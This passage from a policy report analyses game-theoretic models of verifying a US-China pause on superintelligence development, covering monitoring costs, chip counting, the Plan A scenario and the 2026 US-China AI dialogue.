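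If both countries stop improving their AI models but keep adding computing power, the gap between their models stays the same. In Gan's model, four times as much compute makes research only twice as fast, so if compute doubles every six months, research capacity doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating later therefore has more compute and catches up sooner, which leaves the leader less time to discover the cheating and restart its own programme.

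Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it, and 0.6 if it waits while the other cheats. Monitoring produces an average of *m* findings a month and costs each country 27*m*.

Cheating must not pay. If the catch-up time is *w* months, inspectors miss a cheat for that long with probability *e*<sup>−*mw*</sup>. A cheat who is caught ends up in a race worth 1.0, so cheating does not pay if:

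2.5 ≥ 1.0 + (3.2 − 1.0) × *e*<sup>−*mw*</sup>, or *mw* ≥ ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 0.383

The burden of monitoring, 27*m*, must also not exceed the 1.5 that each country gains from cooperation, so *m* can be at most about 0.0556. Together the two conditions require a catch-up time of at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or about 6.89 months.

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time in months | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
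|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring good enough to deter cheating would cost more than cooperation is worth. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could last until month 31.8, when too little of the planned 36-month pause would remain for a cheater to catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, the pause could not begin.

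At the start, enough monitoring to deter cheating has only a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time. Deterrence works in the model because a country loses a lot if its attempt fails, but a government that feared a disaster from one successful attempt would want a much higher chance of catching it. Raising that chance to 90 per cent would require each country to spend about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating.

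The dates depend on several strong assumptions:

- Either country would rather cheat than comply, if it could do so safely.
- Every finding is true and public, and the leader can restart immediately.
- The follower can secretly run its full research programme.
- The follower gains a strategic advantage simply by passing the halted leader.
- The time available to discover cheating by the leader stays at 12 months.
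- Monitoring costs only resources and gives away no secrets.

Katzke and Futerman reject the first assumption. They think a superintelligence race is so dangerous that each country would prefer to hold back as long as it believed the other was doing so. Inspectors would then only have to reassure each side that the other was holding back, which is easier than deterring a country that wants to cheat. Which view is right depends largely on how dangerous governments believe a race would be.

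The third assumption probably makes cheating look too easy, because if inspectors counted chips, a cheat would have only part of its computing power left. The fourth matters just as much. In Gan's example, the leader would restart after 36 months and still reach the most advanced level first, so the follower would have to use its lead before then. The last assumption leaves out the drawback that Coe and Vaynman consider decisive.

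Other choices change the date considerably. It would come forward to month 10.9 if restarting were delayed by two months, or if compute doubled every three months. A follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up 4.4 months from the start, which rules out any agreement at the baseline cost. If both countries also promised to do the same safety research, and could verify it, cooperation could last until month 25.5.

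Gan also assumes milder risks in his payoffs than in the rest of his scenario. With the scenario's figures, cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let a cheat pull ahead than restart, so its threat to restart would not deter anyone.

These dates are not forecasts, but the mechanism is plausible wherever a cheat's hidden compute keeps growing. A limit on new chips would therefore help a pause last. But the draft agreement would let chip production continue under monitoring, because its drafters value what people could do with the chips.

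### Plan A and open research

Plan A, part of the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, includes a much longer pause. As Gan describes it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only in audited clusters. Both countries also make their research transparent.

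Open research would make the inspectors' job easier, because any hidden project would be suspicious, whatever it was studying. Article VIII of the draft agreement takes nearly the opposite approach and forbids publishing banned research. Secrecy makes it harder to tell whether a laboratory is obeying the rules. But open research could give better methods to anyone with a few unmonitored chips. It might also make the two countries more equal, and in Gan's model, countries that are nearly equal have less time to respond to cheating.

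A five-year pause is more than three times as long as the period of cooperation in Gan's main example. Plan A would therefore need much cheaper monitoring, slower growth in computing power or a greater shared fear of racing.

### The US-China dialogue

The US and Chinese governments have so far agreed only to talk about AI. Their officials discussed it during trade consultations shortly before President Xi's state visit to Washington (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). During the visit, from 23 to 25 September, the two sides agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, 2026).

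Analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) thought the United States and China were unlikely to cooperate substantially soon, because both see AI as central to their economic and military competition. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said both wanted to avoid a catastrophe but would find it very difficult to take aggressive action together.

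The US-China AI talks had not yet taken place on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said each side should be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident involving its models. Neither government had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after a warning. Neither appears to have announced any result from the talks since.

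The channel does not limit research, so inspectors have nothing to verify, and it depends on a government's willingness to report its own failures. It could still be useful under a later agreement. Baker and colleagues suggest that when monitoring produces an ambiguous sign of cheating, states ask for clarification before demanding closer inspections or a temporary shutdown of the data centre. States could use the existing channel to ask, once the two governments have decided who should answer.
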